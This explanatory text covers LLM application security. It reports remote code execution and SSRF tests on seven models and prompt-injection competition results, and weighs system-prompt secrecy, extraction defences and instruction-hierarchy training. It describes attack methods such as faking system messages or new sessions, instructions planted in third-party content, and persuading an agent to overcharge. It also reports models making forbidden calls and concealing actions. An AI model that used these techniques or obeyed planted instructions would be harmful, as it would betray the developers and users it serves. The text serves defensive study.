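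An attacker can do more damage if the application runs general-purpose code. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by running programs that a model writes. A visitor could try to get the model to write a program that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. Security engineers call it *remote code execution* when an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

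Researchers have found many such flaws in real software. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites a study that examined six frameworks for building AI applications and found 13 vulnerabilities, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. The same study tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite later work by Tong Liu and colleagues that examined 11 frameworks and found 20 vulnerabilities, 11 of which were listed in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in systems that use language models and the software around them.

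Developers may not realise that a step in their application can run code. One application that Fengyu Liu and colleagues examined passed the model's reply to a template engine, software that fills in the variable parts of a web page. Template engines also evaluate expressions, so a user could get the model to write one that ran a command on the server.

A similar risk arises when a browser runs a chatbot's output as code. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got DeepSeek's chatbot to produce a script, which the chat page ran instead of displaying as text. The script could read the data that kept the user logged in. A customer who did this to the shop would gain little in her own browser, where she is already logged in. But if the shop saved the conversation and an employee opened it in a page with the same flaw, the script would run with the employee's login.

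### A test on seven models

Models can differ greatly in their resistance to attack, even within the same application. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a mock concert-ticket site, and tested it with seven models in April 2026. Its assistant had one function, which fetched the contents of any web address. The server also had an administrative service that required no login but accepted requests only from the same machine. Visitors could not reach this service directly, but the assistant's function could because it ran on that machine.

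A *server-side request forgery* is an attack that gets a server to make requests the attacker cannot make. In this test, the attacker supplied the forbidden address, and the model could either fetch it or refuse. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded for each goal when the system prompt contained no restriction.

| Model | Find out whether a service is running | Read user records | Change data, with confirmation | Change data, with an empty reply |
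|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt. The model gpt-oss-120b never disclosed the user records, but it made the forbidden change every time. A developer who tested only for leaks would have concluded that it was safe. The ten trials were not independent because they took place in one conversation. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter as the request was repeated.

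The researchers' method of counting successes could also miss some completed actions. If the assistant's reply contained any text, an attack counted only if the model made the request and the assistant then repeated the result to the user. An attack that made the model delete an account without mentioning it would therefore have been counted as a failure. If the reply was empty, the researchers checked the server's log, which is a better test for unauthorised actions.

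Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then put a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others. None of the direct attacks worked after that. They write that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model can reason about them, but the list was part of the prompt, so its effect still depended on the model.

On Llama 3.3, an instruction planted in a concert review succeeded in 6 of 10 trials without the list and in all 10 with it. The researchers conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack more effective on this model, but they had also added text to the review that claimed to extend the list, and that change may explain the increase.

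### What people achieved in public competitions

Attackers who can adapt their messages are a harder test than a fixed set of requests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every kind of task.

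The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated functions and a goal for the attacker. In one, which closely resembles the shop, an agent working as a medical clerk can look up any of 100 patients but has instructions in its system prompt to look up only the current user. The attacker has to obtain another patient's record. In other scenarios, the attacker plants text in content that the agent will read, such as the description of a public event returned by a calendar assistant's search.

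| Goal | Success through the user's own messages | Success through third-party content |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Attacks through third-party content succeeded nearly five times as often overall as attacks through users' own messages, and almost nine times as often for prohibited actions. This difference may partly reflect the scenarios, because the published examples use one channel each and have different goals and functions. The overall rate for users' own messages also includes prohibited content, which is disallowed text and not an escape from the user role. The 7.8 and 4.2 per cent rates measure attempts closer to those the shop's customers would make.

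Unusually, Zou and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing successes by user sessions rather than attempts, and one session can presumably contain several attempts. The table's combined rate for both channels was 12.7 per cent, while dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4 per cent. Even 4.2 per cent is a high rate for an attacker who can start new sessions.

These figures measure whether the model wrote the forbidden call. For example, in a scenario where the attacker had to overwrite someone else's data, a program checked whether the model had called the function with another user's number. A real application might have rejected the call. An unauthorised action requires the model to write the call and the application to accept it. The competition measured only the model's failure, in applications that had no check to reject the call.

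Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that sells insulin to knowingly charge $350 a vial, ten times the permitted price. A participant convinced the model that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, and it made the sale. Zou and colleagues class this as a false positive because the model did not think it was breaking the rule. The result would have been the same for the company that owned the agent, since the agent used a permitted function with a forbidden price.

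Many successful attackers imitated a more authoritative role, commonly by faking system instructions, reasoning or the start of a new session. The winning Freysa message had also faked a new session. Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark. Models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after a single attempt from this collection, and most models came close to 100 per cent after ten. Since the collection contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, these rates apply to an attacker with access to proven methods.

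*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller contest, held in September 2025, whose results were counted by player instead of by attempt. Of the 217 active players, 98 per cent solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 per cent solved the last of the 11, which had several layers of defence. The success rate was about 82.5 per cent for challenges that required manipulating the model's output and 74.6 per cent for those that required extracting data.

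Gray Swan's next large competition covered only attacks through third-party content, so its results don't measure how often users succeed with their own messages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, usually, hide it from the user in its final reply. The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

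These rates are much lower than the 27.1 per cent of 2025, but they do not show that agents had become that much safer. The models and scenarios were different, the researchers divided by attempts instead of sessions, and attackers had to conceal what they had done. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16 per cent of attempts produced the harmful action, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply. However, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which call they had to produce, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

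A model with a low average attack success rate can still have particular weaknesses. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. Dziemian and colleagues' collection included 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5. When they tried these on the other models, between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

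Gray Swan held new rounds of the competition through August 2026 and then organised a three-week bug bounty for indirect prompt injection, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. The bounty targets models inside the software that companies use to run their agents, so an attacker may have to get past that software's checks as well as the model's training.

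## Whether a system prompt should be treated as a secret

The developer of a shop's AI assistant has a reason to hide its system prompt, because a customer who knows the refund function's name and the assistant's rules can more easily get an improper refund. But customers can extract many prompts with little effort, so she must either guard the text more closely or write it so that she loses little if someone reads it. OWASP, the software security body, recommends the second approach. Some researchers warn that a leaked prompt still helps attackers, and some companies regard their prompts as valuable property.

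### OWASP's case against secrecy

OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from its 2025 list of risks). If a customer extracts a prompt that contains a database password, OWASP considers the fault to be storing the password there. If the prompt sets out which users may change which records, the fault is that the application leaves that decision to the model. Hiding the prompt better would not correct either fault. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many restrictions by using the application, without seeing the prompt's exact wording. A customer could find the shop's refund limit this way in about nine questions.

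One of OWASP's examples doesn't fit this position well. A bank's chatbot has a prompt that states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP writes that the bank should keep such rules confidential because attackers who know them can get past them. But knowing the limit helps an attacker get past it only if the model, rather than the bank's own software, enforces it, and OWASP warns against relying on the model this way in the same entry.

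Some rules lose their value once people know them, even if code enforces them. Suppose the shop's staff review every customer who claims more than three refunds a month. A dishonest customer who knew this would stop at three. The developer can keep such a rule out of the system prompt and put it in the code that counts refunds, because the model doesn't need it to talk to customers.

OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition of the list, after checking its experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP's project, the new list has an entry for "hidden context exposure". The entry covers system prompts as well as developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas (structured descriptions of functions). Developers should assume that outsiders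 can discover all of these.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post by a security company, describes the entry as a renamed and expanded version of the 2025 one. The entry moved from seventh place to eighth, while excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more functions or permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third. The ranking suggests that a developer with limited time should check what her functions can do before trying to hide their descriptions.

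How serious a leak is depends on the hidden text. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from SecureFlag, which sells security training, rates a leak as informational if the text contains no secrets or security rules. It rates a leak as critical if the text contains passwords, or if the application relies on that text staying secret to control who can do what.

### What an attacker learns from a prompt

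Zheng and colleagues argue that reading a system prompt is a form of reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before attacking it. The prompt can show which instructions take priority, when the model refuses and what exceptions it makes. For example, an attacker who reads that the model gives detailed answers in an educational context knows to claim that context.

The prompts extracted from Claude Code show the kind of detail that can leak. The main agent's instructions allowed help with authorised security testing and hacking competitions, but not with destructive techniques or attacks that overload a service. One subagent could only read files, while another could run commands and had rules against certain risky operations in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. An attacker who read these prompts would know which part of the system could do damage and what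 sort of permission to claim.

Nayan and colleagues make the same argument, and OWASP accepts part of it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids the model from running code, then uses a prompt injection tailored to that rule to run code on the server. In SecureFlag's example, an attacker obtains only the tools' names and parameters and uses them to plan later attempts.

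The Freysa game fits the argument, since the winning message redefined the payout function by name and the game's code was reportedly public. But one win doesn't show how much that knowledge helped. To measure that, researchers would have to have two groups of attackers try to make a model take the same forbidden action, and give only one group the prompt.

The reconnaissance argument is compatible with OWASP's advice. A leaked prompt can make an attack on the shop's functions more likely to succeed, but it doesn't add to what those functions can do. But if the prompt contains a password, an attacker who reads it may be able to log in to the database without persuading the model of anything. Keeping the prompt secret can therefore slow an attacker down, but it doesn't limit how much damage they can do.

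### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in a federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged in its complaint that Pathway was trying to get its full system prompt, including the worked examples in it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get into the service and then making dozens of prompt-injection attempts. Pathway asked the court in June to dismiss the case, and Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Pathway called the suit speculative and an attempt to thwart competition.

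The central legal question was whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. American law protects valuable business information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and others cannot readily discover it by proper means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still qualify. OpenEvidence could answer that Pathway had used someone else's credentials, which would be improper even if asking the questions was not.

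The court never decided the question in the Pathway case. Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in another of its cases. OpenEvidence had sued Doximity in June over similar conduct, and called its system prompt its "crown jewels" in that complaint.

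A judge later let most of the Doximity suit go ahead, including claims of computer fraud and breach of contract, and let Doximity pursue counterclaims for false advertising and defamation. OpenEvidence had already dropped its trade-secret claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* lists the status of extracted prompts among the issues that the Pathway suit raised but did not resolve.

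The lawsuits show that a company may have a commercial reason to keep its prompt confidential, regardless of the prompt's role in security. OWASP's advice doesn't rule that out, because a company can take legal action against someone who copies its prompt and still design its software as if everyone had a copy.

### Companies that publish their prompts

Other companies publish prompts voluntarily. Anthropic has posted the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, as a record of the changes it makes to them. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after someone changed one without authorisation and Grok started bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations. The company said the public would be able to review and comment on every change.

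The Grok incident illustrates a drawback of secrecy. Whoever writes a system prompt can influence what millions of people read, and users who cannot see the prompt have trouble telling a deliberate instruction from a quirk of the model. Publishing the prompt makes such instructions easier to notice. Outsiders can also test whether the published version is the one in use, as Zheng and colleagues in effect did when they extracted a prompt from Grok that closely matched the published one.

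Claude and Grok also show that a large chatbot service can operate with its main instructions public. This is only weak evidence about the shop, because a general chatbot's prompt mostly covers tone and conduct and contains no wholesaler's name. Published prompts may also be incomplete. Willison pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's published versions left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which would be among the most useful parts to someone planning an unauthorised tool call.

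### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

A developer who wants to keep her prompt hidden will probably start by telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this defense with JustAsk, their automated extraction program, on four models whose prompts they knew. They measured how close in meaning the extracted text was to the real prompt. The mean similarity was 0.719 with no protection, 0.676 with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 when the prompt also described known kinds of extraction attack.

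Zheng and colleagues report these results as reductions of 6.0 and 18.4 per cent. Those percentages assume that a complete failure would score 0, but any two system prompts resemble each other somewhat. If unrelated prompts scored 0.4, say, the plain instruction would have removed

(0.719 − 0.676) / (0.719 − 0.4) ≈ 13 per cent

of the similarity that came from extraction, and the description of attacks would have removed about 41 per cent. The longer warning may therefore be more useful than the reported figure suggests. Even on this assumption, well over half of the extracted similarity remained.

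An earlier contest tested whether combining methods worked better. At the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), teams tried to protect a secret string in a model's system prompt. They could use instructions, filtering code and a second model that checked the replies. Other teams then tried to extract the strings, and they got past every defence at least once. The contest produced more than 137,000 conversations, so a defence may have held through many attempts before it failed, but one success is enough to expose a password.

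### Filters and disguised prompts

An output filter blocks or edits any reply that overlaps with the system prompt. If it checks only for the prompt's exact words, a paraphrase or translation gets past it. If it also blocks paraphrases, it may block legitimate answers, because the shop's assistant has to be able to explain the refund policy it follows.

A visible block can leak information. If a customer asks the assistant to repeat the names of several wholesalers and the filter blocks only one reply, the customer has probably found the right name. PromptKeeper, another defence, avoids an obvious refusal. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to a reply to test whether the reply reveals the prompt. If it does, PromptKeeper generates a new reply with a dummy prompt in place of the real one.

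Nayan and colleagues compared five defences against two automated attacks that adapt their messages to earlier replies. The table gives the lowest and highest results across both attacks and four models. In the third column, a leak counts only if the whole prompt appears in the recovered text. The last column gives similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Defence | Method | Whole prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
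|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Sandwich Defense | Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | Removes prompt text from replies | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a disguised version | 1–14% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | Regenerates replies that reveal the prompt | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
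| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious questions | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

The output filter stopped most complete copies of the system prompt but let through much of its meaning, as expected when attackers can change the wording. Repeating the instructions around the user's message worked much less well and had almost no effect on one of the models.

The models were GPT-2 and small open models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. The secret prompts came from a public collection. The ranking of the defences may carry over to larger models, but the percentages probably won't.

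Prompt Obfuscation, the disguised version in the table, is one of several defences that change the prompt itself. ProxyPrompt replaces the prompt with another that aims to produce the same behaviour, so an attacker who extracts the replacement doesn't get the developer's wording. SysVec encodes the instructions as numbers inside the model, so there is no prompt text in the sequence for the model to repeat. It requires access to the model's internals, which the shop's developer lacks because she rents the model through an API.

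These methods suit a company such as OpenEvidence, which is concerned that a competitor might copy the text. They protect individual rules less well, because a customer can still infer the £40 limit from the assistant's answers.

### Detecting a series of linked questions

Nayan and colleagues developed AdvGuard, the last defence in the table. It examines only the user's messages, before they reach the model, and looks for both single suspicious questions and series of related ones. It doesn't need the prompt, the replies or the model's internals, so the shop could put it in front of a rented model.

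AdvGuard first uses a small classifier to score how much each message looks like an extraction attempt, and it can block a message that scores above 0.8. It adds the other messages to a graph as points, and connects each new message to the most similar earlier one if their embeddings are similar enough. Nayan and colleagues set that similarity threshold using 10,000 harmless messages.

Unrelated questions mostly stay unconnected, while repeated attempts at the same goal form a growing cluster *C*. AdvGuard scores the cluster by adding up the similarities along its lines:

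*s*_C = Σ sim(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ), summed over each connected pair of messages in *C*.

A cluster of 30 messages has 29 lines, because each message after the first connects to one earlier message. If every similarity is 0.8, the score is 29 × 0.8 = 23.2. A statistical test picks out clusters whose scores are unusually high compared with the others.

Someone who asks a model to revise the same letter 30 times will also produce a large cluster, so a high score isn't enough to identify an attack. A neural network examines how the lines are arranged. Ten rewordings that each follow from the last form a chain, while ten variants of one question form a star, and both can have the same total score. Neither shape proves bad intent, but the network learns which arrangements are typical of attacks. If it classifies a cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

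With attacks mixed into separate, unrelated questions, AdvGuard caught between 91.14 and 100 per cent of the attacks (its recall) and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless messages (its false-positive rate). With attacks mixed into real conversations, it caught all of them and wrongly flagged between 1.34 and 3.42 per cent of harmless messages. The check added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

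In the tests with unrelated questions, one message in ten was an attack, which is probably far more than the shop would receive. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, AdvGuard would flag about 34 harmless messages for each attack at a false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent, and about one at 0.1 per cent. The rate was below 1 per cent in most of those tests, but the best result with real conversations was 1.34 per cent, which would mean about 13 false alarms for each attack. AdvGuard can end a customer's session, so the shop would lose some legitimate conversations.

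Nayan and colleagues use the graph only once a cluster has 30 messages, and rely on the single-message classifier until then. JustAsk's longest conversation took only 11 turns, so the classifier would have to detect such an attacker without the graph. The classifier alone caught only 69 per cent of attack messages in one test on real conversations, though it caught at least 95 per cent in another test with different attacks. All the messages in the evaluation were in English.

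Nayan and colleagues exclude several kinds of attack from their claims. AdvGuard follows one session at a time, so it isn't designed to catch people who divide their questions among several accounts or separately identified sessions. An attacker could also vary the wording enough that AdvGuard doesn't connect the questions. They expect both methods to require more messages, which is reasonable, but a patient competitor could still succeed. They also exclude side channels, such as the length of the model's hidden reasoning, and attacks that arrive only through documents or tools.

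### What belongs in a prompt

No defence in these tests kept every prompt secret, so the developer should decide what to put in the prompt by asking what would happen if a customer read it. The next table applies this question to the shop's original prompt and some additions to it.

| Content | Consequence if a customer reads it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and length of replies | None worth worrying about | System prompt |
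| The £40 refund limit | More customers may ask for the full £40 | System prompt, and the code of `refund_order` |
| Names and descriptions of functions | An attacker knows what to aim at | Model's input, without functions or details the task doesn't need |
| Rules for spotting refund fraud | Dishonest customers stay just inside them | The code that applies them |
| The wholesaler's name | Competitors learn who supplies the kettles | The shop's own records |
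| Passwords and access keys | An attacker may use them without the assistant | Secure storage that only the tools' code can reach |
| Other customers' details | Their privacy is lost | The database, behind a check on who is asking |

The developer can publish the first three without making the shop less secure, as long as the refund function enforces its own limit. The last four should never be in a prompt. Although she can replace a leaked password, she can't undo the leak if a competitor learns who the wholesaler is.

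OpenEvidence's prompt is a harder case because the model needs the valuable text to work. A company in this position can't move the text out of the prompt, so it has good reason to pay for filters, monitoring and lawyers. These measures can make copying slower and more expensive, and the company can tolerate an occasional leak if the text contains nothing that would give a stranger access to its systems.

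## Training models to keep the roles apart

Since customers can probably read the shop's system prompt, the developer needs the model to obey it even when a customer knows its contents. AI companies try to get this by training models to give a developer's text more authority than a user's. In OpenAI's own tests, users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions now fail almost every time. It is less clear whether the models have learned to recognise who wrote a text or only what attacks look like. A low success rate for attacks also protects the shop less than it seems to, because a customer can keep trying.

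### The instruction hierarchy of 2024

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The models often gave a stranger's instructions the same priority as the developer's. The researchers proposed giving system messages the most authority, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

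A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits with the higher-ranking ones. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to reply in Spanish, it should. If the customer tells it to forget the refund limit, it should ignore that and carry on with the conversation, or refuse if it can't proceed otherwise. Wallace and colleagues also wanted models to turn down requests unrelated to the developer's purpose, such as asking a car dealer's chatbot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics.

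"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes a way to make training examples of compatible instructions. A language model writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. The parts are placed at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model being trained learns to give the response it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

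For training examples with conflicting instructions, a model wrote system messages containing a rule and user messages meant to trick a model into breaking it. The correct answer was usually the one the model being trained would have given if it had never seen the user's instruction. In tasks such as translation, the model had to treat every instruction in the user's text as more text to translate.

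"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes separate training examples for system-prompt extraction. The model learned to refuse requests for the prompt or for secrets in it, but to answer basic questions, such as whether it had a web browser. Some examples taught it to answer as if there were no system prompt. When a user asked what the very first message of the chat said, the model was supposed to reply that the user's question was the first message. A model trained this way may deny having a system prompt when it has one, so its denial is weak evidence that there isn't one.

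Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained similarly but without them. They report that defence against system-prompt extraction improved by 63 per cent. Robustness also improved, by up to 34 per cent, against kinds of attack left out of the training, including attempts to extract passwords and to elicit disallowed text. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that resembled attacks. They expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

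### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI has since put a developer level between the system and the user. The system level now belongs to OpenAI, so the shop's instructions rank below OpenAI's. OpenAI also gives an authority level to each policy in its Model Spec. Neither developers nor users can override its "root" and "system" rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Other policies are defaults that a user's request can outrank. For example, if a user asks the model to insult him for fun, his request generally outranks the default policy against abuse.

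OpenAI uses 596 prompts, covering 225 specific points, to test whether its models comply with the Model Spec. One of those points is that a model must follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express that rule mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that meet the demands of role *i*, counting down from the top. Then

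*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The shop's instructions allow only responses that refund £40 or less. No such response meets a customer's demand for £400, so the demand has no effect. If the same customer also asks for a reply in Spanish, the formula, taken literally, would discard both requests, because *C*ᵢ contains only responses that satisfy all of the customer's requests. The researchers say the model should ignore only the conflicting instruction, so the rule works as intended only when applied to one instruction at a time.

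### Training against an automated attacker

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. A model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, even if it understands which instruction has priority. A model used for scoring can make mistakes, and the model being trained can score well by refusing everything.

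The researchers therefore chose simple tasks that a short program could score. Each task had a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model wrote a message for the space, tried it on the current version of the model in training, and revised it based on the result, repeating this a limited number of times. The model in training then answered the finished message several times and learned from the scores. The attacker model didn't change, but its messages became harder to resist because it was testing them on a model that kept improving.

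Guo and colleagues included some training tasks that only looked forbidden, to discourage blanket refusals. In one, the high-ranking instruction contained a password marked as not confidential, and the model failed if it refused to reveal the password. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

GPT-5-Mini-R is GPT-5-Mini after the full training. The table shows how often each model followed the higher-ranking instruction in five of the tests.

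| Test | What the lower-ranking message tries to do | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Password | Get a password from the developer's prompt | 98% | 100% |
| TensorTrust | Defeat a defensive prompt from an online game | 76% | 91% |
| Tutor Jailbreak | Get the answer to a maths problem from a tutor | 97% | 99% |
| Developer–user conflict | Override the developer in a longer conversation | 83% | 95% |
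| System–developer conflict | Override the system message from the developer's role | 86% | 86% |

Across all 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The training did not make the model better at upholding system messages against developers, and its ordinary answers got slightly worse. GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-5-Mini-R's.

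Robustness to instructions planted in tool output rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal test, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark.

OpenAI has since built a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers, in an internal copy of the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The company called its earlier models "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red and said it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

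TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the resulting models, failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of its indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the system or the developer, as the shop's customers would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones.

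These scores are far better than anything available in 2024. But OpenAI used a GPT-Red attacker to train both models and GPT-Red evaluations to test them, so the scores partly measure resistance to the kind of attacker the models trained against. They are weaker evidence of how the models would fare against someone who attacks differently.

Better training also makes it more important for the application code to give each text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to anything inside a privileged tag. If the shop's developer pasted a supplier's brochure into the system prompt, the training meant to protect her would make the model more likely to follow an instruction hidden in the brochure.

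### Separate fields for instructions and data

Some applications can use a simpler rule. A program that summarises documents, for example, must follow its developer's instruction and ignore any instructions in the documents. StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to follow this rule.

StruQ puts the developer's instruction in one field and the document in another, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copy of a marker from the document, then searches again in case the deletion has created a new one. The researchers then fine-tune a model on examples that each contain an instruction, some data and a correct answer. In some examples, they add a stray instruction to the data, but the correct answer still responds only to the original instruction. The model learns to follow the instruction field and to treat everything in the data field as material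 to work on.

SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also trains the model on wrong answers. For each input *x* with a planted instruction, it uses a good answer *y*₊ that follows the developer and a bad answer *y*₋ that follows the planted instruction. Training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)) ] ),

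where π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ gives those of a fixed copy from before training, β controls how strongly the preference counts, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. StruQ rewards only the good answer, so the bad one may remain fairly likely. The SecAlign researchers reported success rates below 10 per cent, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training.

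Neither method fits the shop's main problem. As Wallace and colleagues note, StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the user's input, but the shop's assistant has to follow most of what a customer asks. The methods suit `read_reviews` better, because the assistant shouldn't follow any instructions in a product review. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to a five-level hierarchy and fills the levels with text based on published policies, style guides and lists of tasks.

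### When a model learns position instead of role

Training a model on a hierarchy doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on simple conflicts, such as a system message that asked for a reply in one language and a user message that asked for another, and then swapped the two instructions. A model that followed the system message would have changed its answer, but the models often followed the same instruction whichever role it came from.

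Nobody was trying to deceive the models in these tests, so clever wording can't explain the failures. But as Ye and colleagues note, such tests can't show whether a model misread the roles or ignored them. OpenAI's results suggest that newer training helps, since GPT-5-Mini-R followed the developer's instructions 95 per cent of the time when they conflicted with the user's.

Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can do well in training without learning roles. If the system message always comes first, a model that obeys whatever comes first scores the same as one that obeys system text. They found this kind of shortcut by placing harmless text before the real instruction, which made their fine-tuned models less likely to follow that instruction. They reduced the problem by changing the numbers that mark each token's position, adding a gap in the numbering between system and user text.

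The role probes showed a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, which seemed to identify system text largely by its position. A shop that tested only short system prompts might never notice the effect, because all its instructions would be near the beginning.

### Marking the role of every token

Between one role tag and the next, a model has to keep track of whose text it is reading. Some researchers instead mark each token. In instructional segment embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model learns one extra list of numbers for each role. If *E*(*t*) is the ordinary embedding of token *t* and *S*(*r*) is the list for role *r*, the model receives

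*e* = *E*(*t*) + *S*(*r*).

The word "refund" in the shop's instructions then differs from the same word in a customer's message before the model has processed either. The application code chooses *r*, and a customer cannot change it by typing.

ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes instructions from data by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens. It takes the numbers in an embedding two at a time and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at a right angle to it, because *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

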